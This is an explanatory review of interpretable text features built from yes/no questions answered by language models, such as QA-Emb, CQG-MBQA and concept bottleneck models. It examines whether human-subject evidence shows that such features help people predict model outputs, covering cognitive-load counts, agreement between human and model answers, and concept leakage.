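# Do question-labelled features help people understand a model? Evidence from human-subject tests

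## Question-labelled features and how people are shown them

A question-labelled feature is a quantity in a machine-learning model whose value is the answer to a stated yes/no question about the input, such as "Does this email set a deadline?". Researchers build models from such features so that people can see what a prediction is based on. Most of this work concerns text, where researchers propose the features as a replacement for embeddings, the usual way to represent text. Only tests with people can show whether seeing the labels helps them understand the model better or merely makes them feel that they do.

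An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an input. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can search, group or classify texts by comparing numbers. The lists usually contain 768 to 4,096 numbers (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025, *LDIR*). The values look like 0.71, −0.03, 0.13, and nothing connects any of them to a property of the text. To classify with an embedding, programmers commonly multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the products. A person could check that sum but would learn little from it, because they wouldn't know what each number means.

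Question-labelled features keep the sum and replace the numbers. Write aᵢ(x) for the answer to question i about the input x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model that supplies the answers, here called the answerer, is either a language model or a smaller classifier that imitates one. It usually produces a probability of "yes", and the designer picks the cut-off above which the answer counts as yes. A second rule, the readout, turns the answers into a prediction. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

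score(x) = b + w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₘaₘ(x)

The bias b is the score an input gets when every answer is no. A yes to question i changes the score by the weight wᵢ. A positive score gives one prediction and a negative score gives the other. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes a probability of one half.

Take an invented classifier for fraudulent email with a bias of −0.8 and three questions. For one particular email it produces this:

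| Question | Answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (bias) | | | −0.8 |
| Does it set a deadline? | yes | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Does it ask you to open an attachment? | no | +1.0 | 0 |
| Does it report a routine update? | yes | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Score | | | −0.5 |

A score of −0.5 corresponds to a 0.38 probability of fraud, so the classifier doesn't flag the email. If the last answer were no, the score would be 0.7 and the probability 0.67, and the classifier would flag it. Unlike a raw embedding, this table lets a person check each answer against the email and work out how a different answer would change the result.

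### Where the questions come from

In *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023), a radiologist on the team listed the questions a specialist would ask to sort chest X-ray reports into twelve categories. This gave 105 features, among them "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?". Flan-T5, a language model small enough to run on a single graphics card, answered the questions for each report, and a logistic regression (the weighted sum above, converted to a probability) served as the readout. The team also tried replacing the 1 or 0 for each answer with the probability that Flan-T5 assigned to "yes" as a share of its total for "yes" and "no". This raised performance by between 0.02 and 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also makes the table harder to read, because a person can picture an email that sets a deadline, but it is less clear what to picture when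 the deadline feature is 0.7.

Their display for a single report has three parts: the text, the features with the highest values, and the features with the highest products of value and weight. In one case, the model had predicted edema (fluid in the lungs), but the reference label was negative. The radiologist went through the top features, reread the report, and concluded that the model was right and the label was wrong. This illustrates the display's purpose well, but it is a single case, and the radiologist had written the questions.

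Experts are expensive, so Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the questions in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*. They used their method, QA-Emb, to predict brain activity recorded by scanners while three people listened to podcast stories. Six prompts produced 674 questions, which a standard selection procedure cut to 29 by discarding redundant features. In one participant, those 29 predicted brain activity slightly better than an older set of 985 word-based features (a mean correlation of 0.122 against 0.118). The readout is again a weighted sum, but its output is a level of activity rather than a class. Benara and colleagues call the 29 questions a human-readable description of the entire model, which is a little generous, since a reader also needs the weights, and every small region of the brain has its own. They display the weights as coloured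 maps of the cortex, one per question. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) uses only six questions, including whether the sentence contains a proper noun.

Asking a language model 674 questions about every snippet of text is slow, so the QA-Emb team also trained a smaller network to produce all the answers in one pass. Its answers predicted brain activity almost as well as the language model's (an average correlation of 0.113 against 0.114, when the network gave its answers as probabilities).

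Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, wanted questions that would work for any text. They argued that the questions a language model writes from a few examples tend to be generic, and that many get a "yes" nearly every time. Their system, CQG-MBQA, generates questions by contrasting groups of texts. It sorts 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters, then shows GPT-4o-mini a few texts from one cluster alongside texts from neighbouring clusters and from elsewhere. It prompts the model for ten questions whose answer is yes for the first group and no for all the others. In the paper's example, "Does it live in water?" fails to single out whales and dolphins because sharks do too, and "Is it a mammal?" fails because giraffes are mammals, but a question about echolocation works. After testing the questions on more texts and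 removing near-duplicates, the team had 9,614 left.

The team estimated that using GPT-4o-mini to answer 10,000 questions for a standard collection of 8.8 million articles would cost about $245,000. Their own answerer, a set of small classifiers on top of an ordinary embedding, would cost about $41.

CQG-MBQA has no learned weights in its final step. It is usually used to judge how similar two texts are, and the more yes answers they share, the more similar they count as. The display is therefore a table with a row per question and a column per text. The published example compares the titles of two medical papers, one on cocoa and one on dark chocolate. Both get a yes for personal health, but only the cocoa title gets a yes for neurological conditions. The team picked the nine questions in the example from the full set of 9,614.

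More recently, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arranged such questions in levels, so that a display can replace several specific questions with one broader question. This gives people less to read, but they no longer see the questions whose answers entered the calculation, and the broader question can have a different answer. In the paper's own example, "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" is replaced by "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?". A tutorial on tax law would get a yes to the first question and a no to the second.

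Information pursuit also shortens the list, by choosing questions one at a time. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, train one network to pick the question whose answer is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the label, given the answers so far, and a second network to turn those answers into a probability. The process stops once the probability is high enough or no remaining question would help. In the email classifier, for example, if the answers so far are "deadline: yes" and "routine update: no", the score is 0.7 without an attachment and 1.7 with one, so the attachment question cannot change the verdict and the reader can skip it. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *IP-CRR*, applied the method to radiology reports with a stock of 520 questions, and allowed "unknown" as a third answer because reports often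 leave a point out. The reader sees each question and answer in order, with the probability of disease after each step. In one example, five questions about the heart lead to 99 per cent confidence that it is not enlarged. However, the readout is now a five-layer neural network, so a person can follow the chain but cannot recompute the probabilities or work out what a different third answer would have done.

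### The argument that human tests have to check

Designers of these systems tend to treat the benefit to the reader as built in. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that if users define the questions themselves, the resulting explanations are guaranteed to be interpretable and useful. Oda and colleagues are more careful and list a fuller human evaluation among the things still to do. The reasoning in the background seems to have four premises:

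1. People can take in the labels in the number shown.
2. People and the answerer would answer the questions alike.
3. People can combine the answers as the readout does.
4. The features are those of the model one wants to understand.

If all four hold, people who see the features should predict that model's output better than people who see raw numbers or only a verdict. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how well a person can predict a model's output, whether or not the output is correct.

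People can easily read three questions and can manage twenty-nine with the list at hand, but no one is going to read 9,614. Displays therefore show only some of the features, as in the X-ray example, where the radiologist saw the top features out of 105. The features shown account for only part of the score, so they can mislead the reader. Suppose the email display showed only the question with the largest contribution. The reader would see a deadline contributing +1.5 and a bias of −0.8, expect a score of 0.7, and be surprised when the classifier let the email through.

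A reader and the answerer can disagree about an answer without anyone noticing. Suppose a fraudulent email is styled as a monthly benefits notice and demands confirmation by Friday. The answerer classes it as a routine update, but a careful reader might disagree, because the notice is bait. The score is 0.7 by the reader's answers and −0.5 by the answerer's, and the verdicts differ only because of the phrase "routine update". Oda and colleagues warn that a very low cut-off can cause this mismatch, because the system will answer yes in cases where a person would answer no. The harm depends on whether the display shows the answers. A reader who cannot see them will get this prediction wrong. A reader who can see them can still add them up and predict correctly, but will come away with a wrong idea of what "routine update" means in this model and apply it to the next email.

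Combining even three answers can be hard. The email in the table has two yeses, worth +1.5 and −1.2. Someone can easily forget the bias, add these to get +0.3, and wrongly expect a flag. People also have their own ideas about which way a feature should count. In the X-ray work, the readout counted apical lucency, a sign of air around the lung, as evidence *against* atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). Medically it should count in favour, since air around the lung is one cause of such a collapse. McInerney and colleagues suspect this happened because radiologists who find something as urgent as air around the lung often don't mention the collapse in their reports. An expert who relied on medical knowledge instead of the printed weights would get the direction of this feature wrong. Over all twelve categories, the ranking of features by weight agreed only moderately with the radiologist's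 prior view of which ones mattered (0.67 on average, where 0.5 is chance), and for lung opacity the agreement was far below chance.

In the systems above, the readout uses only the answers, so its predictions do depend on the labelled features, but readers can't see how the answerer produced those answers. McInerney and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a model for predicting deaths in hospital with the feature "Is the patient at risk of death?". The feature predicts very well but explains almost nothing, because the answerer has to solve the whole problem. In CQG-MBQA, the answers themselves come from an ordinary embedding, so they still depend on its unnamed numbers.

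The premise fails if the features belong to a stand-in for the model people are trying to understand. Suppose a company filters its email with a conventional embedding and trains a separate question-based model to explain the filter. An employee could learn the question-based model perfectly and still mispredict the filter wherever the two disagree.

A designer can make the fourth premise true by building the predictor on the answers, and can make the first more likely to hold by removing questions. The second and third premises are about people, and I don't see how to establish them without testing participants.

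Even in tests with human participants, the comparison needs care, because a person who sees no features can often predict an accurate model's answers by working out the right answer. Any benefit from the labels therefore shows mainly on inputs where the model errs.

### Concept checklists and other near relatives

No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have shown human participants question-labelled dimensions and raw embeddings side by side, so the evidence has to come from related displays. The closest is the concept checklist.

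A concept bottleneck model first detects named concepts in an input and then predicts from those concepts alone, usually by a weighted sum. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be "red head" and "hooked beak". Each concept is a yes/no question in noun form. Ge and colleagues, for example, rephrase the fact that the heart shape is normal as "Did the report mention that the heart shape is normal?". The formula for the score is the same as in the email example, so an experiment in which people read a concept checklist provides direct evidence on whether they can take in labels and combine them. Many concept bottleneck models also let the user correct a concept and rerun the prediction.

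*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports that earlier user studies found concept-based explanations informative, easy to interpret, and helpful for predicting a model's output and, to some extent, for judging it critically. These benefits are distinct, since a participant can find a checklist easy to read and still predict the model's output badly with it.

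Sub-question probes are even more like question-labelled features. They show a person a model's answers to smaller questions about an input, next to its answer to the main question. But the model may not have used the smaller answers to reach the main one, so the fourth premise isn't guaranteed to hold. It also isn't guaranteed for verbal feature descriptions, which are short texts that researchers attach to a model's internal units after training.

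Experiments usually compare question-labelled features with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most influenced a prediction, often as a heat map. On the fraudulent email, a saliency map might colour the words "by Friday", and the reader would have to guess whether the deadline, the date or the tone had mattered. Most saliency maps are calculated separately, after the model has been trained. Ge and colleagues repeat a common objection that the pattern may be an artefact of the method rather than evidence of how the model reached its prediction.

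Results from concept checklists apply less strongly to question-labelled text features. A checklist may have a few dozen concepts, often chosen by people, whereas CQG-MBQA has thousands of questions written by a language model. Many of the checklist experiments also use images. People can quickly check "red head" against a photograph, but to check "Is there an emphasis on the importance of variables?", a question from the cocoa example, against a paper's title, they first have to decide what counts as emphasis.

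## Readability measured by counting questions

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that gives people the list of labels from a question-based text embedding and checks whether they can take in that many, or any other experiment on how well people understand these embeddings. Designers instead compare systems by counting questions. Benara and colleagues call their embedding concise because it needs only 29 questions. Sun and colleagues report a figure for "cognitive load", a term psychologists use for the mental effort a task demands. They support their claim that CQG-MBQA is easier to interpret than its rivals with this figure and the cocoa and chocolate example, neither of which involved test readers.

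To get the figure, they write each text's answers as a row of ones and zeros, multiply the two rows position by position, and add up the products:

load(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ

A product is 1 only when both answers are yes, so the load is the number of questions with a yes for both texts. Take two texts and six questions:

u = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0)
v = (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0)

The products are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to a load of 2. The load is meant to be the number of questions a person would need to read to see why the model rates these texts as similar.

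Those two questions don't settle the matter, though, because the similarity score also depends on the yeses that the texts don't share:

similarity(u, v) = load(u, v) / √(yeses in u × yeses in v)

For the pair above, this gives 2/√(3 × 3), or 0.67. Replacing v with a text that has the answers (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) leaves the load at 2 and the shared questions unchanged, but lowers the similarity to 2/√(3 × 5), or 0.52. A reader with only the shared questions couldn't tell the two pairs apart. Sun and colleagues seem aware that differences matter, since their cocoa example includes questions on which the two titles differ, but their count leaves such questions out. Two texts with no yes in common get a load of zero, although someone who wants to know why the model treats them as unrelated may have hundreds of questions to go through.

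### What 449 questions mean for a reader

Sun and colleagues computed the load on seven standard collections of text pairs that people had rated for similarity. The last column below gives the rank correlation between the model's scores and those ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Representation | Average load | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-tokens | 6 | 56.2 |
| QA-Emb variant | 1,467 | 65.2 |
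| CQG-MBQA | 449 | 77.6 |

The best conventional embedding in the comparison reached 85.9. Sun and colleagues reconstructed the QA-Emb variant by generating questions the way QA-Emb does and answering them with their own classifiers. Its load of 1,467 shouldn't be used to judge the 29-question embedding for brain activity, whose load can never exceed 29.

A person who reads four words a second would need about 19 minutes to read 449 ten-word questions and about an hour to read 1,467. That is the time for one pair of texts, often just two sentences, and it doesn't include checking any answers. Hardly anyone would read either list, even though CQG-MBQA's is about a third as long as the other. People who see concept-based explanations tend to prefer 32 concepts or fewer, as a later section describes. In practice, a designer would show a selection of the questions, and the average load does not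 measure how well that selection represents the rest.

Bag-of-tokens, in which each feature records whether a particular word or word fragment occurs in the text, has the lowest load because two short sentences can't share many words. Sun and colleagues illustrate the weakness of word-by-word methods with a pair of sentences, one saying that most people in the world like Apple and the other saying that they do not. The sentences share seven words, and by the formula above their similarity is 0.88. A person can check this in seconds and see exactly why the score is so high, but the representation misses the "not". Questions about topic, tone and purpose capture more of the meaning, but hundreds of them can apply to a single sentence, and each one answered yes for both sentences adds to the load.

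The count therefore favours features that rarely apply. An answerer that said no to every question would get a perfect load of zero. A designer can also lower the load without changing the questions, by raising the cut-off for a yes. Sun and colleagues present the cut-off as a setting for users, who could choose a high one when they are in a hurry and a low one when they need detail. Agreement with the human ratings falls as the cut-off rises. A higher cut-off shortens the list by removing the answerer's less confident yeses, including any that would have explained the score.

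### General questions in place of specific ones

Oda and colleagues made a more careful attempt to shorten the list by building a hierarchy of questions. They sort the texts into 40 large groups, then split each group into five three times over, which gives about 5,000 small groups. A language model writes questions for the groups at every level. After filtering, the second level has 861 questions, the third 3,462 and the fourth 13,914. To link the levels, they turn each question into a statement and use a second model to estimate how likely one statement is to follow from another. Each specific question's "parent" is the general question whose statement is most likely to follow from the specific one.

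The display then shows each parent once, so three shared questions about health might become one, reducing the load from 3 to 1. Oda and colleagues report that this reduces cognitive load while maintaining task performance. The change in display could hardly have affected performance, because the system still computes similarity from the specific answers.

The example with the question about physical or anatomical concepts shows how this can lose useful information. The first text is a search query about what level of blood pressure is too low, and the second is a passage that answers it. The anatomical question also replaces "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?", and the shared health topic is a good reason to call the two texts similar. A person who saw only the replacement might think the texts were about something other than health, such as a drawing class.

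The replacement can also hide mistakes. For both texts, the answerer said yes to "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?". Many readers would dispute that answer for a search query. But the question's parent is "Is the article concerned with enhancing understanding or skills?", which sounds reasonable, so a reader of the shorter list has no reason to object. The shorter list also doesn't show how many answers each parent replaces. If thirty shared answers have a parent about medicine and one has a parent about sport, each parent takes up one line, although medicine contributed thirty times as much to the load.

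The general statement also does not always follow from the specific one. Oda and colleagues report that, for many pairs of levels, more than 67 per cent of the specific questions passed their check, which required an estimated probability above one half. Up to a third could therefore have failed in those pairs. The check is less independent than it could be, because the same model chose the parent questions and judged the links.

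It would be more honest to compute the similarity from the general questions themselves, because people would then read the questions that the model actually used. The third level alone has a quarter as many questions as the fourth, and its agreement with human similarity ratings was 78.8, compared with 79.3 for the fourth. The drop was larger in document search, where the score fell from 31.6 to 27.3. Oda and colleagues had too many questions to inspect more than a sample by hand, so they call for a more comprehensive human evaluation.

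### Whether a higher count means more effort

The idea of counting came from *COGAM* (2020), a study that did involve people. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues wanted to predict how hard it is to read the charts that explain a model. Their models estimated house prices by adding up a contribution from each feature, such as the number of rooms. A chart can show a feature's contribution as a curve or, if each extra unit always adds the same amount, as a single bar. The researchers divided each curve into "visual chunks" wherever it changed direction, and gave straight lines and bars their own weights. A yes/no feature would take one bar in this scheme.

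To set the weights, they recruited people online and kept the 305 out of 1,318 who passed a chart-reading test. Each person studied charts for 4, 8 or 12 features, knowing that they would have to recall them afterwards. Each extra bar added about 5 per cent to the study time, and each chunk of a curve about 4 per cent. But even an equation that also included the participant's age and accuracy of recall explained only 34 per cent of the variation in study time (on a logarithmic scale). The equation also can't apply far beyond the range tested, since for 449 bars it would multiply the study time by more than two billion.

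The main experiment compared three displays of a house-price model: one with only bars, one with only curves, and COGAM's, which mixed the two. Of 1,858 people who tried, 398 passed the screening, and each saw one display. People got through the bars and the mixed display faster than the curves and remembered them better, as predicted from the count. Their ratings of their own mental effort didn't differ between displays. Abdul and colleagues suspect this is because everyone found the task demanding.

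Participants then got their charts back and answered questions about changes, such as how much the price would rise if a given feature went from one value to another. This time the order reversed, and the bars led to the largest errors, followed by the mixed display and then the curves. Some participants complained that the bars left them to do the multiplication and that negative values were confusing. Question-labelled features avoid the multiplication, because an answer is either 0 or 1, but they still have negative weights. More importantly, the bars were quick to read but the worst for working out what the model would do, which is what interpretable features are supposed to help people understand.

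Abdul and colleagues also warned that text would need its own counting unit, based on sentences or units of meaning, and checks on participants' verbal ability. The CQG-MBQA formula gives every question a weight of one, whether it is about food or "the importance of variables".

A later experiment found a much stronger link between counts and effort. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading single curves from a set of 144, with the labels removed. The number of chunks explained 69 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, and 86 per cent after a logarithmic adjustment. Part of the improvement over COGAM probably comes from averaging at least twelve ratings per curve, which evens out differences between people. Abdul and colleagues instead predicted individual study times. Kruschel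 and colleagues point out that perceived effort is not a direct measure of interpretability, although in a preliminary analysis people misread values more often on curves with higher predicted effort.

The two studies also differ on how effort grows. In COGAM's equation, every extra item increases the time by a fixed percentage, so each one adds more time than the last. In the ratings, going from one peak or trough to two could matter more than going from eleven to twelve. Both may be right, because the equation comes from timing people as they memorised whole sets of charts, while the ratings are opinions on single curves. But the difference makes it hard to say how much a reader gains when the load falls from 1,467 to 449.

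### The kind of item matters more than the number

The experiments closest to testing how people read a list of questions used written rules instead. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules described what fictional aliens like to eat or which medicines they need, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In three separate tasks, participants worked out the model's recommendation for an alien, checked a given recommendation against the rules, and judged whether changing one detail about the alien would change the recommendation.

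Six experiments had 150 recruits each, and the analysis included the 367 people who passed the practice questions and didn't stall. Lists had 2, 5 or 10 rules. Each extra rule added only about a second to the time people took to answer correctly, and this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings (food and medicine). Repeating the same terms across more rules had no significant effect. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the rules rely on, added about six seconds in both settings.

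How the concepts appeared also mattered. Lage and colleagues either wrote the combination out wherever a rule needed it, or defined it once under a name and used the name in the rules. They expected names to help by shortening the rules, but people took about 13 seconds longer with named concepts in the medical setting and 8 seconds longer in the food setting. Lage and colleagues suggest that names make a list harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. They also wonder whether the extra time would shrink as people got used to the names.

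This is a problem for replacing several specific questions with a general one. Each replacement improves the count, but a phrase like "physical or anatomical concepts" is itself a name for several things. Participants in the rule experiments could at least look up what a name meant, but readers of the shortened list have no definition to consult.

None of these kinds of complexity significantly changed how often people were right. Lage and colleagues had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, and believe that the difficulty showed up as extra time instead. Motivated participants can stay accurate by taking longer when there are ten rules, but nobody has measured whether people would stay as accurate over 449 questions or stop reading.

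## Do readers and the model answer the questions alike?

As in the fake benefits notice example, a reader and the answerer can interpret the same question differently. People may also disagree about what a question covers, and a classifier that imitates a language model using less compute adds its own errors. Researchers have mostly measured these gaps separately, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

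### How far people agree with each other

If people disagree among themselves, the answerer has no single human reading to match. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) measured agreement for a system that grades pupils' short written answers. For each exam question, GPT-4.1 reads pupils' responses and lists about 15 statements that occur in them. Another language model then compares each response with each statement and gives a 2 for a direct paraphrase, a 1 for a partial one and a 0 for none. Each label has a weight, and the sum of the weights determines the grade, so the system closely resembles the email classifier, but with three possible answers instead of two.

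To check the labels, seven people labelled 50 pairs of response and statement in each of three subject areas. Five were volunteers and two were on the research team. All had PhD-level training and teaching experience, and none had seen the models' labels.

| Subject area | People with each other | GPT-4.1-mini with people | o4-mini with people | Fine-tuned Llama with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
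| Science | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Reading, informational texts | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Reading, literature | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The first column of figures gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kim and colleagues consider these values good, although the value for literature is only just above the usual minimum of 0.667. Experienced teachers working on a defined task are also likely to agree with each other more than casual readers of a list of questions would.

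The other columns use quadratic weighted kappa, which also equals 1 for perfect agreement but penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They compare each model with the majority vote of the seven people. A majority vote evens out differences between individuals, so the 0.90 for science doesn't mean that the model agrees with people better than they agree with each other.

Most of the agreement comes from easy cases. People gave a 0 to an estimated 70 to 86 per cent of all pairs, depending on the area, and the models matched them well on those pairs. The models did far worse on partial paraphrases, with agreement scores between 0.11 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A yes/no question has no middle label, so a model has to answer yes or no even in these partial cases, and a reader may well give the opposite answer.

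On literature, the Llama model agreed with people much better than o4-mini did, even though it learned the task from o4-mini's labels. The fine-tuning may have helped, because the team kept only the outputs that matched o4-mini's final answer after repeated attempts. But with only 50 pairs, a few labels could account for much of the difference. Most of the published 95 per cent intervals are only 0.01 or 0.02 wide, which is implausibly narrow for so small a sample.

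### Language models against reference answers

Benara and colleagues tested the language models that answer the questions in their text embedding on 54 collections of texts, each with a yes/no question and known answers. The models, mostly small ones from 2023 and 2024, were fairly accurate on average. They did worst on the seemingly simple question "Is the input about math research?", where accuracy was close to 50 per cent, the level of guessing. They answered yes to most of the texts that should have got a no, because those texts came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and contained numbers and mathematical notation. A reader who saw only the yes would wrongly think that such a text was about math research.

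Benara and colleagues attribute such failures to hard tasks and to prompts that weren't tailored to those tasks. They also note that the texts averaged more than 50 words, whereas their brain-activity model uses ten-word snippets. Newer language models would probably do better. But the reference answers also reflect one decision about what counts as mathematics, and a reader could reasonably include a paper on statistical methods in chemistry.

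For images, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared the concept labels of three general-purpose vision models with reference annotations. Precision is the share of a model's yes answers that the annotations confirm, and recall is the share of the annotated yes answers that the model finds. On photographs of birds, Grounding DINO reached 97 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall. On celebrity faces, with concepts such as hair colour and glasses, the best model reached 69 and 67 per cent. Scores were lowest on computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes, which people would find the easiest. The best model there reached 32 and 30 per cent. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the models' training data, and they expect that larger models might do better. A good match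 on one kind of input is therefore weak evidence that the model will match well on another.

Poor labels needn't hurt a model's predictions. In the coloured scenes, the task was to say whether a red pill-shaped object was present. A model that learned its concepts from the vision model CLIP scored 0.96 out of 1 on the task but only 0.31 on the concepts. A model that learned from the reference annotations scored 0.99 on both. It would be hard to tell from the predictions alone that the first model's concepts didn't match their names.

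A follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a model that detects "orange" in a red apple where a person sees "red". It proposes having experts label a small share of the images and spreading their labels to similar ones. With as little as 1 per cent of the data labelled, the concepts were more accurate than those of models that relied on a vision model alone, and the stated probabilities more closely matched how often the concepts were present. The same approach might work for text questions, and even a small sample of human answers would show which questions the answerer interprets in an unexpected way.

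### Classifiers that imitate a language model

Sun and colleagues report that the lightweight classifiers in CQG-MBQA reproduce the language model's answers with 96 per cent accuracy. The small network that imitates QA-Emb's answerer reaches 88.5 per cent. Both figures measure how well one model copies another, without comparing either model's answers with people's.

Suppose people agree with the language model on 90 per cent of the answers, and the classifier matches the model on 96 per cent. People and the classifier could then agree on anywhere from 86 per cent, if the classifier deviates only on answers that people accept, to 94 per cent, if its deviations all correct answers that people dispute. If people agree with the language model on only 60 per cent, a classifier that copies the model perfectly will also agree with them on 60 per cent.

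The 96 per cent also depends on how often the answer is no, which should be most of the time for questions meant to single out small groups of texts. If 5 per cent of texts get a yes to a question, a classifier that always said no would be 95 per cent accurate but useless. And if the 4 per cent of errors is spread over all 9,614 questions, each text has about 385 answers that differ from the language model's. Benara and colleagues argue that single errors matter little to their brain-activity predictions, because each prediction draws on many questions and snippets, but a single error does matter to a reader who is looking at that particular answer.

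CQG-MBQA's step for filtering out bad questions doesn't ensure that the model answers them as people would either. The language model answers each candidate question for a few texts from the group the question should single out and a few from outside it. The question's quality is the share of yes answers inside the group minus the share outside. If the model answers yes for four of five texts inside and one of ten outside, the quality is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. A question that the model interprets in a strange but consistent way can score as well as one it interprets the way people do.

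### Birds labelled by species

Reference answers can differ from what a person sees. CUB, the standard test for concept bottleneck models, contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. A single crowdworker with no expertise in birds supplied each annotation, from a list of 312 attributes. Some workers might call a belly red and others rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which introduced these models, took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows had black wings in the annotations, every crow was labelled as having black wings. The paper then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species after the vote.

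When a majority vote across a species' photographs sets the labels, a sparrow photographed from behind can be labelled "striped breast" even though a person looking at the picture can't see its breast. The vote also removes differences between males and females, or between young and adult birds.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species labels match the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82 per cent of cases, or 84 per cent when only the annotations workers felt surest about are counted. A model that answered from each photograph as the workers did would therefore be about 82 per cent accurate by the species labels, yet a standard concept bottleneck model trained on those labels gets 95 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can only get that far above 82 per cent by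 recognising the species and supplying its typical attributes. A "yes" for "striped breast" may then mean little more than that the bird looks like a Savannah sparrow.

To see which part of the bird drives each answer, researchers built a model that bases each concept score on one small patch of the image. When they trained it on species labels, the patch was near the correct body part only 18 per cent of the time for concepts about the body, compared with 80 per cent for concepts about the head. The head is a good clue to the species, so the model used it to answer questions about other parts. Training on labels for individual photographs reduced the problem, but many answers still came from the wrong place. The patch was near the correct part 46 per cent of the time for body concepts and 59 per cent for head concepts.

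Something similar could happen with text. CQG-MBQA's classifiers, which work from a general embedding, might output "yes" because the text resembles others on the same topic, even if it doesn't contain the specific thing the question is about.

### When the same answers lead to different predictions

A reader can agree with the answerer on every yes and no and still be unable to predict the model. This happens when the readout uses the answerer's confidence and the display shows only the rounded answer. Suppose the email classifier from earlier receives these two emails:

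| Question | Shown for both | Probability of yes, email A | Probability of yes, email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it set a deadline? | yes | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Does it ask you to open an attachment? | no | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Does it report a routine update? | yes | 0.51 | 0.99 |

If the readout multiplies the weights by the probabilities, the scores are:

A: −0.8 + 1.5 × 0.99 + 1.0 × 0.40 − 1.2 × 0.51 = 0.47
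B: −0.8 + 1.5 × 0.51 + 1.0 × 0.01 − 1.2 × 0.99 = −1.21

The classifier flags A, which it gives a 0.62 probability of fraud, but does not flag B, which it gives a probability of 0.23. The reader sees the same answers for A and B, so treating those answers as 1s and 0s gives −0.5 for both.

The probabilities may reflect uncertainty about whether "when you have a moment this week" is a deadline, but they can also carry information unrelated to the question, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the answerer gives "routine update" a probability of about 0.51 for fraudulent notices and 0.99 for genuine ones. The screen shows "yes" for both, but the readout can learn to treat a probability near 0.51 as a sign of fraud.

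*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses leakage in a task where a model classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. If the model's only concept were "Is it a 4?", the correct answer for both a 9 and a 0 would be no. But a 9 looks more like a 4, so it might get a probability of 0.2 while the 0 gets 0.01. The readout can use that difference to tell the odd digit from the even one, although the concept was never meant to separate them.

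*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the correct label, c the yes/no answers, ĉ the probabilities behind them, and H the uncertainty that remains about y. If half the emails with the answers yes, no and yes are fraudulent, the answers leave one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. If the probabilities settled every one of those cases, no uncertainty would remain, and the leakage for them would be one bit.

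Human labels don't prevent leakage. Debole and colleagues tested for it in 2025 by giving a simple classifier only the concepts least related to the label and checking whether it predicted the label better from the model's concept scores than from the true answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on the celebrity faces was 0.41 for the model trained on human annotations and between 0.42 and 0.99 for the models trained on machine labels. On the birds, the model trained on human annotations leaked most, with 0.10 against 0.02 or less for the others.

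Rounding the answers before the readout uses them, as CQG-MBQA does, gives the two emails the same result, but it can also reduce accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues trained simple classifiers to name a bird's species from a model's concept scores. With a standard model trained on the labels of individual photographs, rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy from 57 to 52 per cent. With species-level labels, it made almost no difference (69.0 against 68.5 per cent), because yes-or-no answers can be enough to identify the species. Rounding ensures that the reader sees everything the readout uses, but the answers may still depend on the wrong evidence.

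### The dispute over whether leakage is a defect

Critics argue that leakage makes a model's reasoning impossible to follow from its concepts and the effect of corrections unpredictable. Some also warn that it lets models exploit accidental patterns in the data. In the position paper *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies that banning leakage would make most of these models useless in practice, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales will make avoidable mistakes unless it gets the missing information some other way.

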